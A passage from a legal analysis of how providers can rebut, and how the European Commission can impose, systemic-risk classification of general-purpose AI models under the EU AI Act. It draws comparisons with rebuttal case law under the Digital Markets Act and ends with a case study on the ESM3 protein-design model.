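They would prefer a broad reading but conclude that the reading about levels of risk fits the Act and the guidelines best. Under that reading, a danger that is about as great in older models as in new ones is not systemic, however serious. A provider could therefore try to show that its model gives attackers no significant help beyond what older models offer. This would be difficult for a model that matches the leading models, because greater ability in science or programming usually makes a model more useful to attackers too.

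### Whether high capability is enough

The exclusion of safeguards is connected to a dispute about the Act's basic test. Article 51(1) places a model in the higher tier if it meets "any" of two conditions, one of which is having high-impact capabilities. The European Commission reads this literally, so in its view those capabilities are enough to put a model in the tier as soon as it has them. The provider may argue afterwards that its model is an exception.

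Hacker and colleagues disagree with the Commission. They argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, and that a model must also present systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, they say, every one of the most advanced models would count as systemically risky, even one with "near-perfect guardrails" that posed no such risk. They would therefore consider evidence of such guardrails, which the Commission excludes.

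The wording of Article 52(2) gives them some support. It allows a model that meets the capability condition to leave the tier if it presents no systemic risks, which would make little sense if capability settled the matter. But the European Commission can cite recital 112 in the Act's preamble, under which a model that meets the threshold is presumed to be a systemic-risk model, not merely one with high-impact capabilities.

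These texts can be reconciled fairly easily. Systemic risk is a separate question from capability, but once a model meets the threshold, the law presumes the risk and the provider has to disprove it. On this reading, Hacker and colleagues are right that capability does not settle everything, and the Commission is right that it doesn't have to prove risk for each model that crosses the threshold. This doesn't resolve whether guardrails should count. The Commission's practical reasons for ignoring them seem stronger to a regulator than to a lawyer reading Article 52(2), and only the EU courts can decide. The dispute doesn't matter for Model X's provider, because both sides agree that a model without high-impact capabilities poses no systemic risk under the Act.

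Hacker and colleagues propose changing the law to separate the definition of systemic risk from the list of models that must meet the extra duties. Lawmakers could then openly choose criteria for the list, such as compute, benchmark scores or the size of the company, without implying that all other models are free of systemic risk. If the EU did this, a provider would presumably only have to argue about whether its model met the criteria.

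Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act uses "systemic risk" as a stand-in for not knowing what these models will do, and so builds the uncertainty into the law. The Act defines high-impact capabilities recursively, as those that equal or exceed the capabilities of the best models so far. Annex XIII doesn't weight its criteria or make clear whether the Commission must consider all of them. Carey also expects the 10^25 FLOP threshold to produce mistakes in both directions, since a model below it could be dangerous if it ran critical infrastructure, while some models above it might pose no systemic risk.

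Carey mentions the right to file a rebuttal, but he also writes that every model above the threshold is in the higher tier regardless of its capabilities. This overstates the problem, because a rebuttal is meant to correct that kind of misclassification. His point about recursion is harder to answer, since the rebuttal uses the same changing definition as the presumption. The uncertainty matters little for a model as weak as Model X, but a provider whose model is close to the frontier can't tell from the Act or the guidelines whether its rebuttal would succeed.

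### How the Commission decides

If the European Commission intends to reject a rebuttal, it first sends the provider a draft decision and lets it respond. This is how the Commission applies the right to be heard in Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The provider also has a right to see its file, subject to the protection of business secrets and other confidential information. This limit could matter a good deal, because the Commission may want to compare the model with rivals' unpublished results. The Commission must give reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the provider's arguments.

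The provider's response to the draft may be its best opportunity to replace forecasts about Model X with actual benchmark scores, because training will have finished if the draft arrives in September. The guidelines do not explicitly provide for new evidence at this stage, but a right to be heard would mean little if the Commission refused to consider the finished model.

The provider has two weeks to prepare its case. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, so the Commission is bound only by the general EU duty to handle matters within a reasonable time. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added more detailed rules in July 2026, but they cover only evaluations of models and proceedings that may lead to fines. A provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days and up to 50 pages to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings. No minimum response time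 is guaranteed to a provider whose rebuttal faces rejection.

Under the regulation, the Commission must take account of the right to be heard whenever it sets a time limit under the AI Act, and it can grant an extension if the provider gives good reasons before the time runs out. This probably applies to the time for commenting on a draft rejection, but it doesn't make the Commission decide any faster.

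### What acceptance and rejection change

Filing a rebuttal does not suspend any duties. According to the European Commission, rejecting a rebuttal confirms that the model is in the higher tier, and the duties apply from when the model met the condition, not from the date of the decision. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the duties end only when it informs the provider.

Model X's training run lasts from 1 May to 29 July. At a steady pace, its compute passes 10^25 FLOP around 9 July, about 77 percent of the way through. Read literally, the rules start the higher tier's duties on that day. The Commission, however, expects risk assessment to begin with the main training run, so a cautious provider would start in May. Suppose the Commission decides on the rebuttal on 15 October. If it rejects the rebuttal, a provider that waited for the answer will have neglected its duties for 14 weeks.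 If it accepts, the duties end that day, but they still applied for those 14 weeks, even though the Commission agrees that Model X does not belong in the tier. Model X would presumably stay out of the tier altogether only if the Commission accepted the rebuttal before 9 July.

A provider therefore has to set up most of the higher tier's safety and security work before it knows whether that work is required. This protects the public if the rebuttal is wrong, and it removes any reason to file a hopeless one to gain time. A good rebuttal also becomes less valuable the longer the Commission takes to decide. The main saving comes after the decision, since the duties would otherwise last as long as the model exists.

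If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, Model X is an ordinary general-purpose AI model with the lower tier's duties. Its provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, if it learns that they will, or if the original information turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

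Suppose the provider decides a year later to give Model X a large amount of reinforcement learning and expects its weighted score to rise from 55 to 80. The improved version still counts as the same model, so the old acceptance covers it at first. But because a central fact is about to change, the provider should notify the Commission when it decides on the training, without waiting for the new scores. The guidelines do not specify a number of days for this second notification. The Commission can also designate Model X under the Annex XIII criteria despite the acceptance, for example if it gains a very large number of business users.

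A provider whose rebuttal is rejected can challenge the decision in the EU courts, but the reassessment procedure in the European Commission's text of Article 52 is open only to models designated under Annex XIII. If the Commission rejects the rebuttal for a strong model in 2026 and the model is far behind by 2028, the Act gives the provider no express right to file again. Hacker and colleagues worry about the opposite, a "moving target problem" in which older models drop out of the tier as newer ones appear, although people still use them and their risks are unchanged. Older models may indeed stop meeting the definition of high-impact capabilities, but it may be hard in practice for them to leave the tier, because their compute still exceeds 10^25 FLOP and the time for a rebuttal has passed.

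No provider's rebuttal appears to be public as of early December 2026. The Commission must publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, but it does not seem to have published one yet. Providers may still have filed rebuttals, since the filings are confidential and Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its decisions on them. Mätzler describes the AI Office's supervision before August 2026 as very cooperative, so the Office may also have resolved some doubtful cases informally. Commercial pride may also discourage companies from filing, since a rebuttal requires them to document for a regulator how far their new model is behind competitors' models.

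## How similar rebuttals have fared under EU platform law

No provider's rebuttal under the AI Act is public, but companies have filed similar ones under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) since July 2023. The DMA imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose services are important gateways for businesses to reach their customers. A company that meets a few numerical thresholds is presumed to be a gatekeeper, but it can contest this. As under the AI Act, the Commission decides these cases, and the EU courts have reviewed some of its DMA decisions.

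### The two rebuttal clauses

*Bytedance v Commission* (2024), a judgment on TikTok from the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, sets out the DMA's thresholds. A company must have an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion, and must offer the service in at least three member states. The service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years.

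Article 52 of the AI Act borrows much of its wording from the rebuttal clause in Article 3(5) of the DMA:

| | DMA, Article 3(5) | AI Act, Article 52 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company may submit | "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate that, exceptionally" | "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate that, exceptionally" |
| When | "with its notification" | "with its notification" |
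| What the exception rests on | "the circumstances in which the relevant core platform service operates" | the model's "specific characteristics" |
| When the Commission can reject the arguments | If they "do not manifestly call into question" the presumptions | If they are "not sufficiently substantiated" and the provider "was not able to demonstrate" the absence of systemic risks |
| What follows if the arguments are strong enough | The Commission "may" open a market investigation | No separate investigation stage |

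In the DMA, "manifestly" is part of the test for whether the Commission can reject a company's arguments straight away. If the arguments pass the test, the Commission can open a market investigation to gather more evidence before deciding. The AI Act has no such second stage, but the Commission's guidelines still use the DMA's test for arguments about a model's capabilities.

It is therefore unclear what an AI provider gains by passing the test. Passing may be enough to leave the higher tier, which would make an AI provider's task easier than a platform's. But the provider may also have to "demonstrate" that its model poses no systemic risks, in which case it would have to prove its whole case in the first filing. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, argued that the Commission had made a similar distinction in other DMA decisions, where it accepted arguments without an investigation only if they "clearly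 and comprehensively" showed that a service was not a gateway. The General Court did not decide whether that distinction was correct.

### Which rebuttals succeeded

The Commission has accepted more rebuttals than the word "exceptionally" might suggest. These are the main outcomes:

| Date | Services | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2023 | Gmail, Outlook.com, Samsung's browser | Accepted without a market investigation |
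| 5 September 2023 | TikTok, Messenger, Facebook Marketplace | Rejected without a market investigation |
| 12 February 2024 | iMessage, Bing, Edge, Microsoft Advertising | Accepted after a market investigation |
| 13 May 2024 | TikTok Ads, X Ads | Accepted without a market investigation |
| 16 October 2024 | X (formerly Twitter) | Accepted after a market investigation |
| February 2026 | Apple Maps, Apple Ads | Accepted without a market investigation |

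In each case where it accepted a rebuttal, the Commission concluded that the service was not an important gateway even though it met the thresholds. ByteDance lost its rebuttal over TikTok's social network but won the one over its advertising service.

The Commission's reasons are clearest for Microsoft's browser, Edge, because the maker of the rival browser Opera challenged the decision in court and lost. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-357/24* (2026), the Commission was entitled to rely on Edge's low usage compared with other browsers. It could also take into account that Edge runs on Blink, a browser engine that leaves Microsoft less control over the product. Edge comes pre-installed on Windows, but the Commission could find that this was not enough to make it an important gateway.

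Services whose rebuttals succeeded could be far behind the market leaders. Edge accounted for 5.8 percent of browser use and was a tenth the size of Google's Chrome, while Bing accounted for 3.6 percent of search and was one twenty-fifth the size of Google Search. TikTok, by contrast, was about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram, and growing. These figures don't provide a cut-off, because the General Court refused to assume that what was true of browsers and search engines also applied to social networks.

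### Why TikTok's rebuttal failed

ByteDance argued that raising doubts about the presumptions should be enough to obtain a market investigation. The General Court disagreed, holding that the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" set a high standard. A company's evidence must undermine the presumptions with a "high degree of plausibility". The company doesn't have to disprove them conclusively, and the Commission can't demand excessive or unrealistic steps from it. But the company, which knows its own services best, bears the burden of proof.

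Most of ByteDance's evidence was true but insufficient. About 82 percent of TikTok's users also used Instagram, and 77 percent also used Facebook. ByteDance took this as a sign that businesses didn't depend on TikTok to reach them. The court replied that using several social networks is normal, and that the figures didn't show how much time people spent on each. An AI provider would have the same problem if it cited its model's factual mistakes in its rebuttal, because the most advanced models make them too.

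ByteDance also submitted figures to show that businesses made little use of TikTok, but these covered only firms that had formally registered with it, a small part of the total. It said that it had no "ecosystem" of connected services like Meta's, but didn't describe how its own services related to each other. This suggests that a provider like the hypothetical Model X's would do better to submit results from a broad set of benchmarks, with the methods, than a few low scores and a statement that the model is behind.

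ByteDance told the court that TikTok had only 5 to 10 percent of the combined users of nine platforms, but the court refused to consider this figure because ByteDance had not first given it to the Commission. The court added that the comparison was wrong anyway because it included YouTube, which belongs to a different legal category. ByteDance had submitted a table on time, but it did not help with one of the three presumptions because ByteDance had used it only to contest another.

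The court also let the Commission ignore general policy arguments, such as the claim that the duties would burden a company challenging larger rivals. An AI start-up that argued only that the higher tier was too expensive could expect the same result.

The court also held, more helpfully for companies, that the Commission can't reject an argument just because it isn't expressed in numbers, provided the argument relates directly to one of the presumptions. It read a recital in the DMA's preamble as expressly excluding only certain economic justifications, such as efficiency claims. The AI Act has no similar exclusion for safeguards. Only the Commission's guidelines rule them out, so a provider could use the judgment to argue that the Commission must at least consider them. The Commission could reply that safeguards do not relate directly to a presumption about capabilities, and this seems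 the better argument unless the presumption also covers risk.

### The appeal

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the higher EU court, on 26 September 2024. The court's Grand Chamber, which hears important cases, held a hearing on 12 May 2026, according to The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe's top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026). ByteDance's lawyers said the presumptions caught fast-growing challengers as well as entrenched companies. Courthouse News reported that the Commission replied that TikTok's rapid growth supported its designation as a gatekeeper.

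In an opinion on 15 October 2026, Advocate General Andrea Biondi advised the court to dismiss the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that Biondi kept the "high degree of plausibility" standard but redescribed it as requiring arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". Biondi also concluded that the Commission must open a market investigation once a company meets that standard, although the DMA provides only that it "may" do so. The opinion is not binding and covers only part of the appeal. As of early December 2026, the judgment appears to be still pending.

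Schrepel, a critic of the DMA, thinks the opinion neglects competition law, under which the authority bears the burden of proof and companies can bring new evidence to court. He searched 1,061 EU judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the ByteDance judgment. The guidelines' test for AI models therefore relies on a standard that has very little case law behind it and that the Court of Justice could still change.

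If the court agrees with Biondi about market investigations, an AI provider could argue by analogy that the Commission must seriously investigate a compelling rebuttal before rejecting it. But Biondi also said that all rebuttal material must come with the notification. That requirement would disadvantage Model X's provider, which has only forecasts to submit at that point.

### Changes before the Commission decides

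On 31 July 2023, Meta limited how many listings each user could publish on Facebook Marketplace, which removed the criterion that the Commission had used to identify business users. Five weeks later, the Commission designated Marketplace using data from the previous three years. In a case that Meta partly won, the General Court annulled the designation of Marketplace (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1078/23*, 2026). The court found that the Commission should have taken the change into account, because courts judge an EU decision on the facts and law at the time of adoption. The Commission had also failed to explain how the change affected its conclusion.

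This part of the case was about whether Marketplace was a type of service the DMA covers, not about Meta's rebuttal, but the rule about facts applies to EU decisions generally. If Model X finishes training while its rebuttal is pending, its provider could cite the Meta case to have its actual scores considered, and the Commission could cite the ByteDance case to exclude them. The provider would be safest including both its forecast and a detailed testing plan in the notification, so that the later scores would support an argument it had already made.

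A designation can stand even if the Commission made mistakes. In the TikTok case, the General Court found that the Commission had wrongly dismissed evidence about turnover and advertising as irrelevant. The Commission had also breached ByteDance's right to be heard by never telling the company that it believed ByteDance did have an ecosystem. The court upheld the designation because the Commission's other reasons were sufficient.

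### Counting rules and equal treatment

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on illegal content and other online harms, puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Unlike the DMA and the AI Act, it has no rebuttal clause, so a platform above the threshold can't avoid these duties by showing it is low-risk. It can still dispute its user count or challenge the law itself.

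The clothing retailer Zalando, which sells its own stock alongside that of other sellers, argued that only the share of its users attributable to the other sellers should count. This would have reduced its total from about 83 million to about 30 million. In *Zalando v Commission* (T-348/23), the General Court ruled against it on 3 September 2025. Zalando could not separate the users who had seen other sellers' offers from those who had not, so the Commission was entitled to count them all.

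AI providers could face a similar problem with training compute. The guidelines exclude compute spent on failed experiments, for example, but include compute spent on discarded samples that helped to produce the training data. A provider whose records don't separate the two may struggle to justify excluding any of that compute. The analogy is imperfect because the guidelines explicitly allow estimates of compute.

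Amazon challenged the user-number threshold itself in *Amazon v Commission* (T-367/23), arguing in part that it violated equal treatment. The General Court dismissed the case on 19 November 2025. It gave lawmakers wide discretion and found that the threshold was not arbitrary, because a platform with a very large audience can expose many people to illegal content. A court would probably defer to lawmakers in the same way if a provider attacked the 10^25 FLOP threshold merely because it catches some harmless models. The provider would have a better argument if it could show that compute was no longer a reasonable sign of high capability.

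### Deadlines

The DMA gives companies more time to prepare a rebuttal than the AI Act does, and it sets time limits for the Commission:

| Step | DMA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Notification and rebuttal | Within two months of meeting the thresholds | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will |
| Commission's decision | Within 45 working days of receiving complete information | No fixed deadline |
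| Market investigation after a strong rebuttal | The Commission aims to finish within five months | None |
| Start of the main duties | Within six months of designation | When the model meets the condition |

ByteDance notified the Commission on 3 July 2023. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July, ByteDance replied on 2 August, and the Commission decided on 5 September. ByteDance had only a week to answer the preliminary views, but it had met the Commission at least four times before notifying, starting in December 2022. An AI provider that expects to file a rebuttal would be wise to contact the AI Office before settling its training plan, since the two-week notification period leaves little time for discussion.

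Because the duties start at different times under the two laws, delay also harms different parties. A slow decision under the DMA postpones the duties, which harms the public. Under the AI Act, delay harms the provider instead, so the Commission has less reason to hurry.

Courts are too slow to help much in either case, and an AI model could be obsolete by the time its provider won. ByteDance still seems to be waiting for a final judgment more than three years after its designation. Meta won its case on Marketplace in June 2026, but the Commission had already removed the service from its list in April 2025 because it no longer had enough business users (Agence Europe, *European Commission expects "limited" impact following cancellation of Meta's designation*, 2026).

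### Where the analogy fails

User numbers are fairly direct evidence of whether businesses need a platform to reach people. Training compute measures what went into a model, and two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in ability. The AI Act's presumption is therefore more likely to be wrong in an individual case, so the Commission has reason to take rebuttals seriously even if it borrows the DMA's strict standard. The General Court justified that standard partly by the DMA's need for quick designations. That justification is weaker under the AI Act, which sets no deadline for a decision, although the danger from an advanced model could also be a reason to act quickly.

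Relative size is also easier to measure for platforms than for AI models. Bing was 25 times smaller than Google Search, but nobody can say how many times less capable Model X is than its competitors, because the gap could change greatly with the choice of tests. Model X's compute is about as small relative to that of the largest models as Bing was relative to Google Search, but this does not prove a similarly large gap in ability.

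TikTok's growth counted against it, whereas a finished AI model normally falls behind as competitors release better ones. But a platform can drop below the DMA's thresholds by losing users, as Marketplace did, while a model's training compute never falls. The DMA also requires the Commission to review gatekeepers' status at least every three years. The AI Act requires no such review for a model that stays in the higher tier because its provider's rebuttal failed.

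Competitors may also have less influence under the AI Act. Opera could challenge the decision on Edge because the court found that it concerned Opera directly and individually. An AI company might try to challenge the Commission's acceptance of a competitor's rebuttal, but it would have to show that the decision concerned it in the same way. It would also need to know about the decision, which the Commission does not have to publish.

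## How the Commission designates a model and gathers evidence

The European Commission can designate a model into the higher tier if the model belongs there but its provider hasn't notified the Commission, or if it matches the best models despite being below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Commission first has to find out that the model exists and what it can do, which is difficult because the provider holds most of the relevant facts.

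### The two routes

Under Article 52(1) of the AI Act, the Commission may designate a systemic-risk model if it becomes aware of one that the provider has not notified. The hypothetical Model Y would be such a case if its provider left the discarded reinforcement-learning attempts out of its compute total and the Commission decided that they should be included, which would take the total past 10^25 FLOP.

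The second route is for models that the Commission judges to be equivalent to the most advanced ones. Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission decide, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that a model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" high-impact capabilities, and Article 52(4) lets it designate the model on that basis. This route has no minimum amount of compute, so the Commission could use it if Model Y's training had stopped at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP but the model matched the leading ones because its provider had trained it unusually well.

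| | Model the provider failed to notify | Model judged equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 52(1) | Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4) |
| What the Commission has to show | High-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP | Equivalent capabilities or impact under Annex XIII |
| When the duties start | When the model met the condition, possibly long before the decision | On designation |
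| Right to request reassessment | None in the Act | After six months |

The starting dates differ because designation only confirms the model's tier in the first case, where the model met the legal condition without any decision. In the second case, the Commission's decision is part of the legal condition, so the model cannot have been in the tier before that decision.

A strong model below the threshold could fit both routes. Article 51(1)(a) covers every model with high-impact capabilities, and passing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them. If Model Y matched the leading models at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission could therefore argue that from that day the model was in the tier and its provider was neglecting its duties. This would be harsh on a company that had followed the Commission's guidelines, which did not require it to notify. The Annex XIII route avoids this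 problem, so the Commission would probably choose it.

The provider of a recent model gets no grace period like the six months that the Digital Markets Act allows gatekeepers, so its testing, incident reporting and security would have to meet the higher tier's standard immediately. It would have some warning, though, because the Commission has to hear its views before deciding.

### The Annex XIII criteria

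Under the annex, which the law firm reproduces in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, the Commission "shall take into account" seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens
- the training compute, in FLOP or as indicated by the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training
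- the kinds of input and output, the state of the art for each kind, and specific types such as biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including how many tasks it can do without more training, how well it can learn new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it has
- its reach in the EU market, which the annex presumes to have a high impact once the model has been available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU
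- the number of registered end-users.

"Shall" suggests that the Commission has to consider all seven criteria, but a model doesn't have to score highly on each of them to be designated. The alternatives in the third criterion are useful when a provider won't disclose its compute, since outsiders can sometimes estimate the cost or electricity use of a training run.

Model Y would be an easy case if it matched the leading models, because its compute is just below the threshold and its benchmark scores would show equivalent capabilities. A popular but mediocre model is a harder case. Suppose a company trains a writing assistant with 10^24 FLOP, 50,000 European businesses register to use it, and it scores well below the leading models on every test. The annex presumes that a model with that many business users has a high market impact. Article 51(1)(b) requires equivalent capabilities *or* impact,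 so on a literal reading the model's reach could be enough for designation.

One weakness of that reading is that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which the writing assistant doesn't have. Its provider could also point out that having 10,000 users meets only one of seven criteria. That threshold is easier to reach than it looks, because the annex counts users to whom the model "has been made available", whether or not they use it. A cloud company with 20,000 registered business customers in the EU might pass it on the day it adds a model to its catalogue. If the Commission treated reach as sufficient, it could designate many ordinary models, so it will probably want evidence of capability as well.

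### How a qualified alert works

Under Article 90, as reproduced on the legal site ai-act-law.eu, the scientific panel may send a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51 for the higher tier.

The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026. The panel has 60 independent experts, and its brief includes model classification, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most of the experts work in academia. They serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom the members chose, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

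The panel was set up later than the Commission's plans required. In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models during the year before its full investigative powers began, but there was no panel to send them for the first ten months of that year.

The rules for alerts are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). Members can decide at any time to prepare one, without a request from the AI Office. To send it, they need a simple majority of the whole panel, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The alert must give reasons and include at least:

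- a point of contact at the provider
- the relevant facts and the panel's reasons for the alert
- any other information that the panel considers relevant.

A majority of the panel's 60 busy members is a fairly high bar for an early warning, particularly about a new model with little evidence. The European Commission justifies this requirement by the consequences an alert can have for a provider. The panel can also hold hearings to gather evidence if at least three members ask for them, but it has to publish who took part and what it concluded, so hearings may not suit a confidential suspicion.

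The panel depends on the AI Office for unpublished information. A rapporteur, the member leading a particular task, can request it only if at least a third of the members (20 of 60) authorise the request. The rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office then decides within two weeks of a complete request whether to ask the Commission to obtain the information. Only an appointed rapporteur can make a request, so members who start preparing an alert by themselves may have to rely on public sources until a rapporteur is appointed.

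The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert. It can ask for more information in the meantime, and the alert doesn't count as complete until that arrives. The office then either closes the alert or uses the Commission's investigative and corrective powers, after informing the AI Board, which represents the member states. If it uses those powers, three panel members advise the Commission on the measures.

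The two weeks are therefore for deciding whether to investigate. The Act sets no deadline for designating a model after an alert, and the Commission doesn't have to follow the panel's view. Oddly, Article 52(4) mentions only alerts on the first ground, concrete risk, although the second ground is the one about classification. This should make little difference, because the Commission can always designate a model on its own initiative after reading the panel's reasons.

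### Powers to obtain evidence

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that the Act requires providers to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. The Office can also evaluate a higher-tier model to investigate its systemic risks.

Neither purpose clearly covers testing a lower-tier model just to find out whether it belongs in the higher tier. If Model Y's provider correctly reports 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and has met the lower tier's duties, there is no breach to investigate. A qualified alert seems to fill this gap, because Article 90 then lets the Commission use these powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter", and the matter can be whether the model meets the conditions for the higher tier.

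If Model Y is on sale through an API, the Commission's AI Office can run most benchmarks as an ordinary customer, without special access. It needs special access to test a model that the provider has not released, or if it suspects that the provider has made the model underperform on tests.

Regulation 2026/1755, which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets detailed rules on access, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission can require access through an API, and to the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the system's internal state while it runs, which evaluators may inspect and modify. It can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, or more. The provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

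The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This matters for classification because a provider that could see the test questions would know which ones to train its next version to answer or fail.

The AI Office has limited staff for this work. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to carry out evaluations for it. When assessing their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably unavoidable in a field where many of the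 best evaluators have worked for the companies. The provider can object to an expert, but it needs manifest and unequivocal proof to have the appointment ended on that ground.

Before fining a provider, the Commission sends it preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to answer. The provider can then ask to see the file. Only named outside lawyers and experts may read the unredacted documents, because these can contain competitors' secrets. The Act's maximum fine also applies to a provider that refuses the Commission access or gives misleading answers.

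The Commission can normally impose a fine within five years of the conduct. For a continuing breach, the five years start only when the breach stops. An information request restarts them, up to a limit of ten years. A provider that never notifies the Commission of its model presumably remains in breach, so it can't avoid a fine just by waiting.

In urgent cases, the European Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage, for instance to health, and the Commission must find that the provider appears to have infringed the Act. A model's tier matters for the second condition because the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply only in the higher tier. The provider of a dangerous model in the lower tier may not have committed any breach that would justify the order, so the Commission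 might have to designate the model first.

Regulation 2026/1755 sets out no procedure for designation or rebuttals. A provider that may have to take on the higher tier's duties for the life of its model therefore has only the general right to be heard.

### ESM3, a biology model outside the usual categories

ESM3 is a family of protein-design models made by EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional structure or keywords about its function, and the model predicts the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3's provider should have to assess and reduce the risk that someone uses it to make a biological weapon. The paper concludes that the AI Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 today, and proposes designation as the easiest short-term remedy.

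They base their worry on a seven-step chain from the intention to attack to the release of a pathogen. They judge that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier: designing an agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective, that nobody has checked them by measurement, and that the chain compresses serious practical obstacles, such as getting materials and a laboratory. Experts disagree about whether biological models currently add much danger.

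The Commission would first have to decide whether ESM3 is a general-purpose AI model, because only such models can be designated under Annex XIII. For a model like ESM3, the guidelines' indicative tests are whether it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and whether it can generate language.

The compute depends on which ESM3 one means. There are versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest, trained on 771 billion tokens, but these numbers don't fit together. The usual formula gives:

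6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The small model would have needed about 165 passes through its data to reach 1.07 × 10^24. The 98-billion-parameter version would have needed only two or three, so the figure is almost certainly for that version.

This weakens the case for designation. The paper focuses on the small version because it is the only one anybody can download, but that version is far below 10^23 FLOP. The largest version exceeds that limit by a factor of ten, but users can reach it only through an API with safety filtering. The three sizes presumably come from separate training runs, so the guidelines would treat them as three models, and designating the largest would not bring the downloadable one into the tier.

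All three versions of ESM3 may not meet the language criterion, because the model generates proteins rather than language. Qureshi and colleagues argue that it does some of what the Commission values in language, since it stores biological knowledge and finds patterns across sequence, structure and function. But the guidelines exclude models trained to simulate physical systems and models that only transcribe speech. A model that handles only proteins looks closer to these examples than to a chatbot.

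The Act itself is more open than the guidelines. It requires "significant generality" and a wide range of distinct tasks, without saying whether the tasks can all come from one field. ESM3 can generate new protein sequences, predict structures, find sequences that fold into a given shape and label a protein's function. Under Recital 98 in the preamble, models should count as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning to predict hidden parts of the data). ESM3 learns this way, so even its small version fits the description.

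Qureshi and colleagues also cite the mention of biological sequences in Annex XIII as a sign that lawmakers had biological risks in mind. That is plausible, but the annex applies only to models that already qualify as general-purpose, so lawmakers may have been thinking of a chatbot that can also read DNA. The mention is better evidence that they were concerned about such abilities than that they wanted a broad definition of "general-purpose".

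If ESM3 did pass the first test, the annex would help with the second. The fourth criterion refers to the state of the art for each kind of input and output, which suggests comparing ESM3 with other protein models rather than with the largest chatbots, which are much bigger and can do far more. Peer-reviewed work presents ESM3 as a leading protein model. The Commission would still have to explain why leading in protein design amounts to capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Four plausible but unmeasured steps in a risk chain would be weak support for that claim in court.

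The Commission could interpret "generality" more broadly, since its guidelines are not binding. However, EU courts generally expect an authority to give good reasons for departing from its own published guidelines, and EvolutionaryScale would have a reasonable complaint if the Commission did so for one model. The paper's preferred combination, designating ESM3 and revising the guidelines, therefore makes more sense than designation alone, and it would also treat similar biological models alike. The paper also lists export controls and an amendment to the Act as further options.

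Designating ESM3 would have a modest effect at first. The model dates from 2024, so its provider would have until August 2027 to comply, and designation would not remove the small version from computers that already have a copy. Designating the next model of this kind before its release would matter more.

The scientific panel is well placed to raise the question because one of its members, Cassidy Nelson, co-wrote an earlier study of the risk chain that the ESM3 paper builds on. But the panel's power is also limited to general-purpose AI models, so a majority of its members would have to interpret that term broadly.

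### Asking the Commission to reassess a designation

A provider whose model the Commission designated under Annex XIII can ask it to reconsider, at the earliest six months after the decision. Under Article 52, the request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision", so the provider can't repeat its original objections or submit evidence it left out the first time. If it thinks the designation was wrong from the start, it has to go to the EU courts, normally within two months.

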